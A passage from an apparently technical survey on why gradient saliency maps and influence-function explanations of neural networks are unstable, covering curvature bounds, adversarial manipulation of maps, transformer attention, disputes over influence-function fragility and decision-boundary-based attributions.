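For large β, softplus is almost identical to a ReLU. For small β, the corner becomes a gentle bend, and the second derivative is never more than β/4. With softplus in the max network, the output is still the same at A and B, but the gradients move closer together:

| Activation | Output at A and B | Gradient at A | Gradient at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.010 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
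| Softplus, β = 100 | 1.013 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 1.074 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 1.698 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |

The Hessian relation also holds here. For β = 1, the Hessian halfway between A and B has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the step from A to B, (−0.01, 0.01), gives (−0.005, 0.005), which is the difference between the two gradients in the last row.

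The table also shows two drawbacks. The network with β = 1 has an output of 1.698 instead of 1.01, so its gradient explains a rather different function. The order of the two features still flips in every row, so the rank correlation between the maps stays at −1 even when a person could hardly see the difference.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input, but with a baseline of (0, 0) its scores also flip, from (1.01, 0) at A to (0, 1.01) at B. The baseline lies on the crease, so the line to A runs through the region where x1 is larger, and the line to B runs through the other region. Each average therefore contains only one gradient. In any ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is likewise constant along the line from zero to the input, because multiplying the input by a positive number does not change which neurons are active. Integrated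 Gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input.

The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0), both lines spend nearly their whole length in the region where x1 is larger, and the scores are (−0.99, 0) at A and (−0.995, 0.005) at B. Averaging along a line makes the scores steadier if the lines to the two inputs pass through mostly the same regions. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite case, where two nearby inputs lie on either side of a ridge in the network's output and the gradients along the two lines are very different.

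### Bounds on the change in a map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, related the change in a map to the shape of the surface in input space formed by all inputs that give the winning class the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point, so its direction changes little between neighbouring points where the surface is nearly flat and a lot where it bends sharply.

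They divide the gradient by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged, and call the result n. For a softplus network whose gradient does not shrink to zero, they prove that two nearby inputs p and q on the surface satisfy

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ_max × D(p, q) ≤ βC × D(p, q)

Here λ_max measures the sharpest bend of the surface near p, D(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface between inputs p and q, and C is a constant that depends on the weights.

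For max(x1, x2), the surface through A and B is an L-shaped line with its corner at (1.01, 1.01), and A and B lie on different arms. They are 0.02 apart along the line and 0.014 apart in a straight line. The difference is small here, but on a strongly curved surface two nearly identical inputs can be far apart along the surface, and the bound then allows their maps to be very different. The curvature is infinite at the corner. Softplus rounds the corner into a bend whose curvature is at most β/√2, so halving β halves the maximum curvature.

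This bound concerns only the direction of the gradient, so it avoids the limitation of the one-layer example. The surfaces of a one-layer network are flat, so the bound is zero and the pattern of the map cannot change. But for deep networks the bound is probably very loose, because the proof uses products of the weight norms of all the layers, which can make C enormous.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived bounds for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, as background to a training method. They use the one-layer model g(w · x). Let M be the largest slope of g and K the largest absolute value of its second derivative. When the input moves from x to x', the plain gradient changes by at most

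K ‖w‖² × ‖x' − x‖

and Integrated Gradients with baseline u changes by at most

(M ‖w‖ + ½ K ‖w‖² ‖x − u‖) × ‖x' − x‖

The bound for Integrated Gradients includes the slope M because the method multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Moving the input therefore changes the scores even in a linear model, though only in proportion to the move. The factor of ½ comes from averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, because points on that line move, on average, half as far as the input does.

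These bounds cannot be used to tell which method is steadier, because the two methods produce scores on different scales and their absolute changes are not comparable. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its distance from a black baseline is 194, which makes the bound for Integrated Gradients much larger than the one for the plain gradient. For a ReLU, K is infinite, so neither bound limits how much the scores can change.

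*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) derives the same expression without assuming a single layer. It replaces M‖w‖ with the fastest rate at which the output can change, and K‖w‖² with the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The expression limits one part of the change in the scores of their own variant of Integrated Gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu note that these two rates are generally intractable for deep networks. The bounds therefore identify what makes a map unstable but do not yield a useful number for a particular classifier.

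### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much maps change. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and a pretrained SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. For each image they computed maps with the plain gradient, with Integrated Gradients and with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.

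Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed the images in two ways. The first added random sign noise, which raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. The second searched, within the same limit per pixel, for the perturbation that changed the map most without changing the predicted label. One version of the search reduced the scores of the pixels that were brightest in the original map, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Each search took 300 small steps along the gradient of a measure of the difference between the two maps. This gradient depends on the network's second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network, so they used softplus during the search and applied the finished perturbation to the original ReLU network.

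After random noise of size 8 was added, about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255, the original and new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of 224 × 224 pixels would share about 2%. Deliberately chosen perturbations lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, without changing the label or greatly affecting the prediction's confidence. Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest of the three to change.

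Even so, the maps largely kept their overall shape under random noise. If many pixels have similar scores, small changes can reshuffle the top 1,000 without moving the bright area. Perturbations chosen to shift the map's centre of mass as far as possible produced the most noticeable changes. In another example, Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed a picture of a truck so that the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck.

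The result for random perturbations is the relevant one for camera noise or image compression. The chosen perturbations matter when someone has a reason to tamper with an explanation. They also show that an image close to the original can have a very different map, but they are little help in estimating how often a user would come across such a map by accident.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed how much control a chosen perturbation can provide. They picked two ImageNet images at random and computed the map of one of them as a target. They then adjusted the other image by gradient descent to minimise

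‖map of the new image − target map‖² + γ ‖new output − old output‖²

where γ sets how strongly the search holds the output in place. In this way they could give a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the images looked almost unchanged, and every image kept its predicted class. The whole output vector typically moved by only about 0.001. They obtained comparable results with three other convolutional networks.

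Integrated Gradients was one of the six methods in this experiment, so the result also qualifies the finding that its maps are hard to change. A limited search may change them less than it changes plain gradient maps, but a more flexible search can still make them show almost anything.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the ReLUs with softplus. If sharp bends make the manipulation possible, rounding them off should undo it. As they gradually lowered β, the maps for the manipulated images lost their resemblance to the target and came to resemble the original maps again. They also attacked the smoothed network directly, as an attacker who knew about the softplus could, and these attacks were substantially less successful.

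This is good evidence that curvature matters, but Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that a small β also makes the gradient maps more like those of guided backpropagation and similar methods. Guided backpropagation maps can stay much the same when a network's weights are randomised, so part of the added stability may come from the maps depending less on the details of the network.

Wang and colleagues asked whether a perturbation made for one explanation method also works on another. Attacking a plain gradient takes far less computation than attacking a method that averages many gradients, so an attacker could develop a perturbation on the plain gradient and hope that it also alters the Integrated Gradients map. Their analysis suggests that a perturbation is less likely to transfer when the network's output surface is smooth, and they report that experiments on image classifiers confirmed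 this. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also attributes fragile maps to input curvature and extends the question to explanations based on attention weights.

### Transformers

The Hessian relation also applies to transformers, but they have another source of instability. An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each patch or word draws on the others. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, point out that these weights also multiply the gradient on the backward pass. A perturbation that redirects attention therefore redirects the gradient too, and high scores can move to another part of the input.

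They observed such movement in a weather model that combines convolutions with attention. The map showed how wind high above France affected the forecast of rain around Paris. Adding noise moved the map's centre of mass by an average of 10 to 15 km, or about four to six grid cells, while the forecast error grew by less than 1%. When the model ran on its own forecasts for five steps, the displacement reached about 115 km. Pooling in the model's convolutional layers can move gradients in a similar way, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attention. They also added noise to only one of the model's 21 input channels, which may partly explain why the forecast changed so little.

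Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Does Explainability Transfer?* tested 1,000 images, slightly perturbing each one three times and recording the largest change in its map. The averages below come from a single run, and lower numbers mean steadier maps. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the others are transformers.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
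|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 | 0.892 | 0.930 |
| Gradient times input | 0.905 | 3.291 | 1.390 | 1.035 | 1.061 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 | 1.085 | 1.745 |

The plain gradient was much less stable on ViT-B/16, in which every patch can attend to every other, than on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. On PVT-v2 it was only slightly less stable than on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients was the most stable of the three methods on ViT-B/16 and the least stable on EfficientViT-B2. On ResNet-50 it was slightly less stable than the plain gradient, so a method that is hard to attack is not necessarily the most stable under small random changes.

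A few extreme images can dominate averages like these. The clearest case is Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives. In a further test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, its median change was 2.0, but its mean change was 18.1 and its largest was 523. *Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes the extreme values to the ratio's denominator, which can come close to zero when every patch affects every other. Plain Grad-CAM, which only averages first derivatives, stayed stable in the same test.

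Myana and colleagues also compared several networks, using 50 random perturbations for each of 100 ImageNet images. For Integrated Gradients, the largest change in the map averaged 0.69 on ResNet101 and between 0.47 and 0.66 on three transformers, which makes the transformers slightly more stable by this measure. A second measure, the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image, was 30 for ResNet101, 21 for ViT-Base, 42 for DeiT3 and 134 for EVA-02. EVA-02 is therefore about as stable as ResNet101 on the first measure but more than four times worse on the second. Neither transformers nor convolutional networks are clearly more stable as a group.

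Curvature also limits gradient methods that look inside a transformer. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal activation with its value from another input and record how the output changes. Doing this for every activation is slow, so a common shortcut estimates the effect as the gradient times the change in the activation. If the change is Δ, the leading error is

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is now the Hessian with respect to the activations. The error grows with the square of the change, and a patch often changes an activation a great deal. Kinks cause errors as well. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the max example are two internal activations with the values they have at A. Replacing x2 = 1.00 with 2.00 raises the output from 1.01 to 2.00, but the gradient at A gives x2 an estimated effect of zero.

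## Instability in explanations by influential training examples

An influence function explains a prediction by scoring each training example for its estimated effect on that prediction. If a network labels a photograph "sunflower", a person usually looks at the few training images with the highest scores. Those images can change when the photograph changes slightly, as a saliency map can. They can also change with the details of training and the approximations used to calculate the scores.

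### The influence formula

Statisticians developed influence diagnostics in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Training looks for the parameters (the network's weights) that minimise the average loss over n examples. If the loss on one example z counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the best parameters shift, and so does the loss on a test example z_test. The influence of z is the rate of that change at ε = 0:

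I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients here are with respect to the parameters, and H is the parameter Hessian of the average training loss. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated change in the test loss is −I/n. A positive change means the prediction would get worse without z.

The derivation starts at the minimum, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Extra weight ε on z adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, so the parameters must move by a Δ that cancels it. For a small move, the gradient of the average loss changes by HΔ, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying Δ by the test gradient gives the change in the test loss.

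The training gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example that the model fits well, so outliers and badly fitted examples tend to have the most influence. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the other examples' losses would rise steeply and larger where those losses hardly change. The test gradient then measures how much that change affects this particular prediction.

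To test whether the inverse Hessian was necessary, Koh and Liang left it out of the influence calculation for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then appeared helpful, and every image with the other label appeared harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

Since the formula contains a Hessian, it is easy to mistake it for a second-order method. A small example shows why it is not one. Take ten points, eight at (1, 0) and two at (2, 8), and fit a line through the origin, y = θx, with the loss ½(θx − y)². The best slope is 2. At that slope, a point at (2, 8) has a gradient of −8, and the Hessian is 1.6, so the formula predicts that removing the point changes the slope by

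−8 / (10 × 1.6) = −0.5

Refitting the line to the other nine points gives a slope of 1.33, a change of −0.67. For a test point at (1, 0), the predicted change in the loss is −1 and the actual change is −1.11.

The error in this example arises because the best slope follows a curve as ε changes, while the formula follows only the tangent to that curve at ε = 0. The Hessian is not the source of the error, since the loss is exactly quadratic and the Hessian describes it perfectly. Because an influence function uses only the tangent, it is a first-order explanation, with one score per training example. It includes the Hessian because even the first derivative of the best parameters depends on the curvature of the loss.

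A network with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is usually too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that need only products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. A network's Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so they added a small number λ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

They tested the result on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time and continued training after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86, even though the original training had not converged.

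Kinks also cause errors in influence estimates. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), which has the same sharp corner as a ReLU. The hinge loss's second derivative doesn't show how close an example is to the corner, and the influence formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the hinge with a softplus curve in the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

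### Small changes to the test image

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether an imperceptible change to a test image could change which training images appear influential. They took an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, on 1,000 images, to tell roses from sunflowers. The network classified 97.5% of validation images correctly. They then perturbed 200 test images.

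Only the test gradient in the formula depends on the test image. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) is fixed for each training image, so Ghorbani and colleagues could find an effective perturbation in a single step. They shifted each pixel value by the same amount, up or down, whichever lowered the combined influence of the three most influential training images.

With adversarial perturbations of size 8, an average of 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5. That is far more than chance, since two unrelated rankings of 1,000 images would share almost none of their top 5. But over the whole training set, the scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had much less effect. At a size of about 10, it lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8.

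In one case, the most influential training images for a picture of a sunflower originally showed other sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, they showed pink and red roses, although the network was even more confident that the picture was of a sunflower. In another case, the ranking almost reversed, and the training images that had helped the prediction most now appeared to harm it most.

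Errors in estimating the Hessian cannot explain these changes, because Ghorbani and colleagues considered only the last layer, which let them do the calculation exactly. The structure of that layer suggests that the changes come from changes in the features that the frozen layers compute from the image. The layer's test gradient is those features multiplied by a number that depends on the prediction error, and that number cannot reorder the influence scores because it scales them all equally.

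Koh and Liang had seen that such features can move far when they altered training images for a similar Inception network, which distinguished dogs from fish. In pixel space, the changes were under 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In feature space, they were about as large as the average distance there.

The reasoning about curvature and dimension for saliency maps also applies here, except that the relevant matrix is the mixed derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input. This matrix matters because it determines how fast the test gradient changes as the image changes.

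### The dispute over fragility

Influence scores can also be wrong for an unperturbed image. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the scores with the results of removing training examples and continuing to train from the existing parameters. They began with tiny networks for the iris dataset, for which they could compute the exact Hessian.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss from 0.51 to 0.97. Widening the single hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, so Basu and colleagues attributed the drop partly to curvature, which makes a local approximation less accurate.

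The next experiments used larger networks. The rank correlations below are for the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
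| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy is generally lower for the larger networks. The effect of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each number also comes from only one test image. With 40 training images, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.16, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

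The rank correlation also depended on which test and training images were chosen. For the small CNN with weight decay, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of influence than for those at the top. This qualifies Koh and Liang's result of 0.86, which covered only the most influential images.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and two test images, all the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable standard at that scale. When they trained the network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Extra training alone can therefore obscure the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

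Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Their replication was not exact, because they retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for its parameters. With the lower layers fixed, the top layer is close to a linear classifier however deep the network is, so this is a weak test of whether depth matters.

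For larger networks, the two groups' results agree. Of the networks Epifano and colleagues tested on MNIST, only the small fully connected one had a significant rank correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters increased. They also tried Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over each parameter instead of a single value. These gave the best influence estimates on the iris data in almost all cases but had no significant advantage in the larger networks.

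Epifano and colleagues objected mainly to how researchers check influence functions. They showed two sets of estimates that both had rank correlations of about 0.85, although one closely matched the actual changes and the other was far off. They also found that the test loss during retraining settled smoothly for the iris network but jumped sharply for the MNIST network. The jump suggests that the parameters had left the original minimum, while the influence function formula assumes that they stay near it.

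These are good reasons to doubt the measurements, but they do not show that influence scores are accurate in large networks. Epifano and colleagues left that question open.

### What influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, made the disagreement more precise by dividing the gap between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

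- Full retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula describes a move away from the trained ones. A network has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
- Damping works like a penalty that keeps the new parameters near the old ones. Retraining has no such penalty.
- Training normally stops before it reaches a minimum. Retraining therefore includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
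- The formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
- Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The other three arise because retraining and influence functions measure different things. To measure the errors separately, they defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

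(1/n) Σ_i D_i(θ, θ_s) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s is the trained network's parameters and λ is the damping. D_i measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from its current value. It is zero when the output has not changed, so without the middle term the minimum would be at θ_s, whether or not training had converged. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z. In other words, the PBRF describes a network that has partly unlearned z while its other predictions and its parameters stay as close as possible to what they were.

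For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation on MNIST between the influence estimates of the change in test loss and three possible targets.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
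| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates barely correlated with the results of retraining from scratch, but most of them correlated strongly with the PBRF. Across all tasks, the tangent and solver errors contributed less to the gap than the other three parts. Wider networks had smaller tangent errors, and depth had no strong effect on any of the five parts.

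The disagreement with Koh and Liang probably comes partly from the choice of examples. Koh and Liang removed the most influential images, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones, whose effects are usually small and hard to distinguish from the other effects of retraining.

The high PBRF correlations are somewhat circular, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF to match what influence functions compute. They show that the calculation is sound, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Someone who asks whether the network would have made the same mistake without a certain photograph in its training set is asking about retraining, and the influence score is a poor guide to that in most of these networks.

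Bae and colleagues reply that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need an exact prediction of what retraining would do. Some evidence from simpler models supports this. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in an email spam dataset and ranked the emails by how much each one influenced its own loss. Checking emails in that order repaired the dataset with less effort than checking those with the highest training loss first.

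### Removing many examples together

A user may want to know the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital. The usual estimate adds up the individual influence scores, which can understate the group's effect. In the line-fitting example, removing one of the two points at (2, 8) lowers the slope by 0.67 and removing both lowers it by 2, but their influence estimates add up to only −1. Each point helps to hold the slope in place, so once one is gone, removing the other moves the slope further.

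Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the missing dependence between examples. They raise the weight on the remaining examples so that the total stays constant, then expand the best parameters to second order in the change in weight. If a group makes up a fraction p of the n training examples, removing it changes the parameters by about

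(1 − 2p) / ((1 − p)² n) × Σ_z H⁻¹ g_z + 1 / ((1 − p)² n²) × Σ_z Σ_z' H⁻¹ H_z H⁻¹ g_z'

The sums run over the group, g_z is the gradient of the loss on example z, and H_z is the Hessian of that loss alone. Each cross-term combines the curvature from z with the gradient of z', because removing z reduces the curvature that limits how far the parameters move when z' is removed. The derivation leaves out third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a squared loss in a linear model and which Basu and colleagues found to be small enough to ignore in their classification experiments.

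In the line-fitting example, keeping the total weight constant changes the first-order estimate from −1 to −1.25. The full second-order formula gives −1.72, much closer to the true −2.

The second-order correction is of order 1/n² for a single example, which is usually negligible, and of order k²/n² for a group of k examples, so it matters when the group is a large part of the data. If the group's average Hessian equals that of the whole training set, the correction is zero apart from the reweighting, so it should matter most for groups that differ from the rest of the data, such as images of a single class.

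The experiments on linear classifiers mostly fit this account. When half of the MNIST training images were removed, the second-order estimate had an over 55% higher correlation with retraining than the first-order estimate. The gain was at least 15% for groups of every size drawn from one class, but marginal for small random groups. Large random groups also benefited. This is a little surprising, but with thousands of parameters, even a random group can differ from the whole dataset in some directions.

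The improvement did not carry over to neural networks. In a network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small at every group size, and neither correlated significantly with retraining. The second-order estimate was only marginally better. Cross-terms correct for the size of the change in the data, but they cannot remove the gaps caused by multiple minima or unfinished training.

Cross-terms also make it harder to find the most influential group. With first-order scores, a user can take the top k examples. With cross-terms, the most influential group may not consist of the highest-scoring individuals, so Basu and colleagues had to search for it with an approximate optimisation method. On synthetic data, this method found groups with higher influence than the top k examples. However, they measured that influence with the second-order formula itself, so the comparison does not show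 that removing those groups would change the model more.

### Language models

Bae and colleagues also applied their analysis to a two-layer transformer language model with 256 hidden dimensions, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They stopped training after ten epochs because the model began to overfit, and unfinished training became the largest part of the gap between influence estimates and retraining. The tangent and solver errors again contributed less than the other three parts. This is relevant to larger language models if their developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, but a two-layer model is weak evidence of how large the errors are in modern models.

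Two of the problems get worse as models and datasets grow. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so its influence scores depend heavily on the method used to approximate the inverse. The weight on one example also shrinks as the dataset grows. Epifano and colleagues calculated it as about 0.0066 for the iris data and 0.000016 for MNIST. In a training set of a billion documents it would be a billionth, and the effect of retraining without one document would be far too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs. Removing groups of documents would have a more measurable effect but would bring back the cross-terms.

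Some researchers avoid the Hessian. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* scores a training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient, partly because this takes less computation. It then differentiates the score with respect to the training image's pixels to show which parts of the image mattered. For text, it cites Grosse and colleagues (2023), who computed influence for individual tokens in large language models. Token scores show which part of a long document mattered, but they depend on the same gradients as the score for the whole document, and on the same inverse Hessian if they come from an influence function.

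## What an unstable explanation tells a user about the decision boundary

People often look at a saliency map because they want to know what would change the network's answer. A rejected loan applicant wants to know which entry on the form to change, and an engineer wants to know which pixels a classifier could do without. These are questions about the decision boundary, and critics argue that a map can lead people to the wrong answers. The argument has three premises:

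1. Users read a map as showing which features would change the decision.
2. The map gives only the slope of the output at one input, which is exact only for infinitesimal changes.
3. Near a bend in the decision boundary, the slope stops being a good guide before the change reaches a practical size.

If all three hold, users will predict the model's behaviour wrongly.

Ghorbani and colleagues write that users in medicine and finance often treat a saliency map as a causal explanation, so that a tumour counts as malignant "because of" the bright region. They also sketch a decision boundary made of straight pieces, with an input near the join between two of them. A small step past the join turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical. Chang and Lipson (2019), in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, write that the reader of an attacked map would conclude that the network recognised a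 monarch butterfly by green leaves in the background and not by its wings. Neither paper tested whether people reason this way.

### The max example with a threshold

Suppose again that max(x1, x2) is the logit of one class, and the other class has a constant logit of 0.95. The network then chooses the first class whenever the larger feature is above 0.95. At A = (1.01, 1.00) the gradient is (1, 0), so x1 seems to control the decision and x2 seems irrelevant. A reader who trusts this gradient expects that lowering x1 to 0.90 will lower the output by 0.11, to 0.90, and flip the decision.

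The output actually falls to 1.00 and stays there, because x2 is now the larger feature, so no value of x1 would change the decision. The map at B = (1.00, 1.01) leads to the same mistake with the features swapped. Both features have to fall below 0.95 to change the decision, and neither map shows this.

The slope at A holds only until x1 has dropped by 0.01, at which point x1 equals x2. The reader needed the slope to hold for a drop of at least 0.06, the distance from 1.01 to the threshold.

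Seeing the maps for A and B side by side would at least make a user hesitate, so the instability is a useful warning here. But a stable map can mislead in the same way. At C = (1.20, 1.00) the gradient is also (1, 0), and it stays the same within 0.14 of C, so no small perturbation can change the map. Lowering x1 to 0.90 still leaves the output at 1.00. The map misleads because there is a kink between the input and the boundary, but it is unstable only if the input is also close to the kink.

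An unstable map doesn't prove that the decision boundary bends. In a deep network, the surface of equal output that passes through the input can bend while the boundary some distance away is straight. The two have the same L shape for max(x1, x2), but they don't have to match in a deep network.

### Whether the map or the reader is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues answer part of the criticism by pointing out that each map is correct at its own input and that the fragility is in the network. On this view, the reader of the map at A makes the mistake of using the slope there to predict the effect of a change of 0.11.

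A map can be wrong, or a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct one, and these errors need different fixes. Guided backpropagation maps can stay the same when someone randomises the network's weights, so the fault is in the maps and the fix is a better method. If the gradient is correct but people apply it beyond the range where it holds, the fix is to state that range more clearly or use a different kind of explanation.

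We can test the reply by imagining a method that removes the instability and gives both features a score of 0.5 at A and at B. The table compares what a reader would expect from each map, starting from A.

| Change from A | Actual output | Expected from (1, 0) | Expected from (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 lowered to 0.90 | 1.00, no flip | 0.90, flip | 0.955, no flip |
| x1 lowered to 0.80 | 1.00, no flip | 0.80, flip | 0.905, flip |
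| x2 lowered to 0.80 | 1.01, no flip | 1.01, no flip | 0.91, flip |
| Both lowered to 0.90 | 0.90, flip | 0.90, flip | 0.905, flip |

Each map leads to the right decision in two of the four cases. The stable map also doesn't show that small changes to x2 at A, and to x1 at B, have no effect on the network's output. An engineer checking whether the network behaves erratically would want to know this, and only the unstable maps show it.

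Another, more general argument against always requiring stability comes from Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), who prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method of scoring features can always both change continuously with the input and point in a direction that would get the user a better outcome. The conflict arises even for f(x) = x². Suppose the decision changes where f reaches 1, and a person can move x by up to 1.2. From x = 0.5 they can only reach the crossing at 1, so the score must be positive, while from x = −0.5 they can only reach the one at −1, so it must be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though they could still change the decision.

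A useful explanation therefore sometimes has to change abruptly between nearby inputs. Fokkema and colleagues show that this can also happen with counterfactual explanations, which give the user a changed input that would receive a different decision. In the quadratic example, the nearest such input switches from 1 to −1 as x passes zero. Linear models avoid this conflict between usefulness and continuity, and the paper gives some broader conditions under which an explanation can have both.

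Ghorbani and colleagues' reply shows that the method isn't at fault, but it doesn't help the user much. In their own example, a doctor uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Knowing the effect of an infinitesimal change to a pixel is of little use to that doctor, however accurate the map is.

### Explanations built from the boundary

A method for informing users about the decision boundary could take its scores from the boundary itself. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) develop this idea in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, starting with a linear classifier. Its boundary is flat, and its gradient is the same everywhere and perpendicular to the boundary. This perpendicular direction, called a normal, gives the proportions in which to change the features to cross the boundary by the shortest route.

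In a ReLU network, the gradient describes only the linear region that contains the input. If no part of the decision boundary passes through that region, the gradient is normal to an imaginary extension of a boundary piece and may not be normal to any real part of the boundary. At A, for example, the gradient points to a boundary at x1 = 0.95, but that piece exists only where x2 is at most 0.95, and x2 is 1.00 at A. Wang and colleagues think such cases are common, because attacks that recompute the gradient at every step usually fool networks more easily than attacks that keep following the first gradient.

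They also work out when the plain gradient is good enough. Let x' be the nearest point on the boundary, n the normal there and g(x) the gradient map. If the map changes by at most λ times the distance moved, everywhere within a radius that includes x', then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x'‖

This result links stability to the boundary only if the map is stable all the way out to it, so stability under imperceptible changes is not enough unless the boundary is that close. At C the map is constant within 0.14, but the nearest boundary point, (0.95, 0.95), is 0.25 away, so the result gives no assurance there. At A the gradient jumps by 1.4 at a crease only 0.007 away, so λ has to be at least 200. The bound is then about 16, which is useless because the actual jump is only 1.4.

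Wang and colleagues offer two replacements for when the plain gradient isn't good enough. Both use x', the closest misclassified input to x. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at x' instead of at x. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses x' as the baseline and averages the gradient along the line from x' to x, so it includes the other linear regions the line crosses. Finding the true x' is computationally intractable for large ReLU networks, so they run several standard attacks and keep the closest misclassified input they find.

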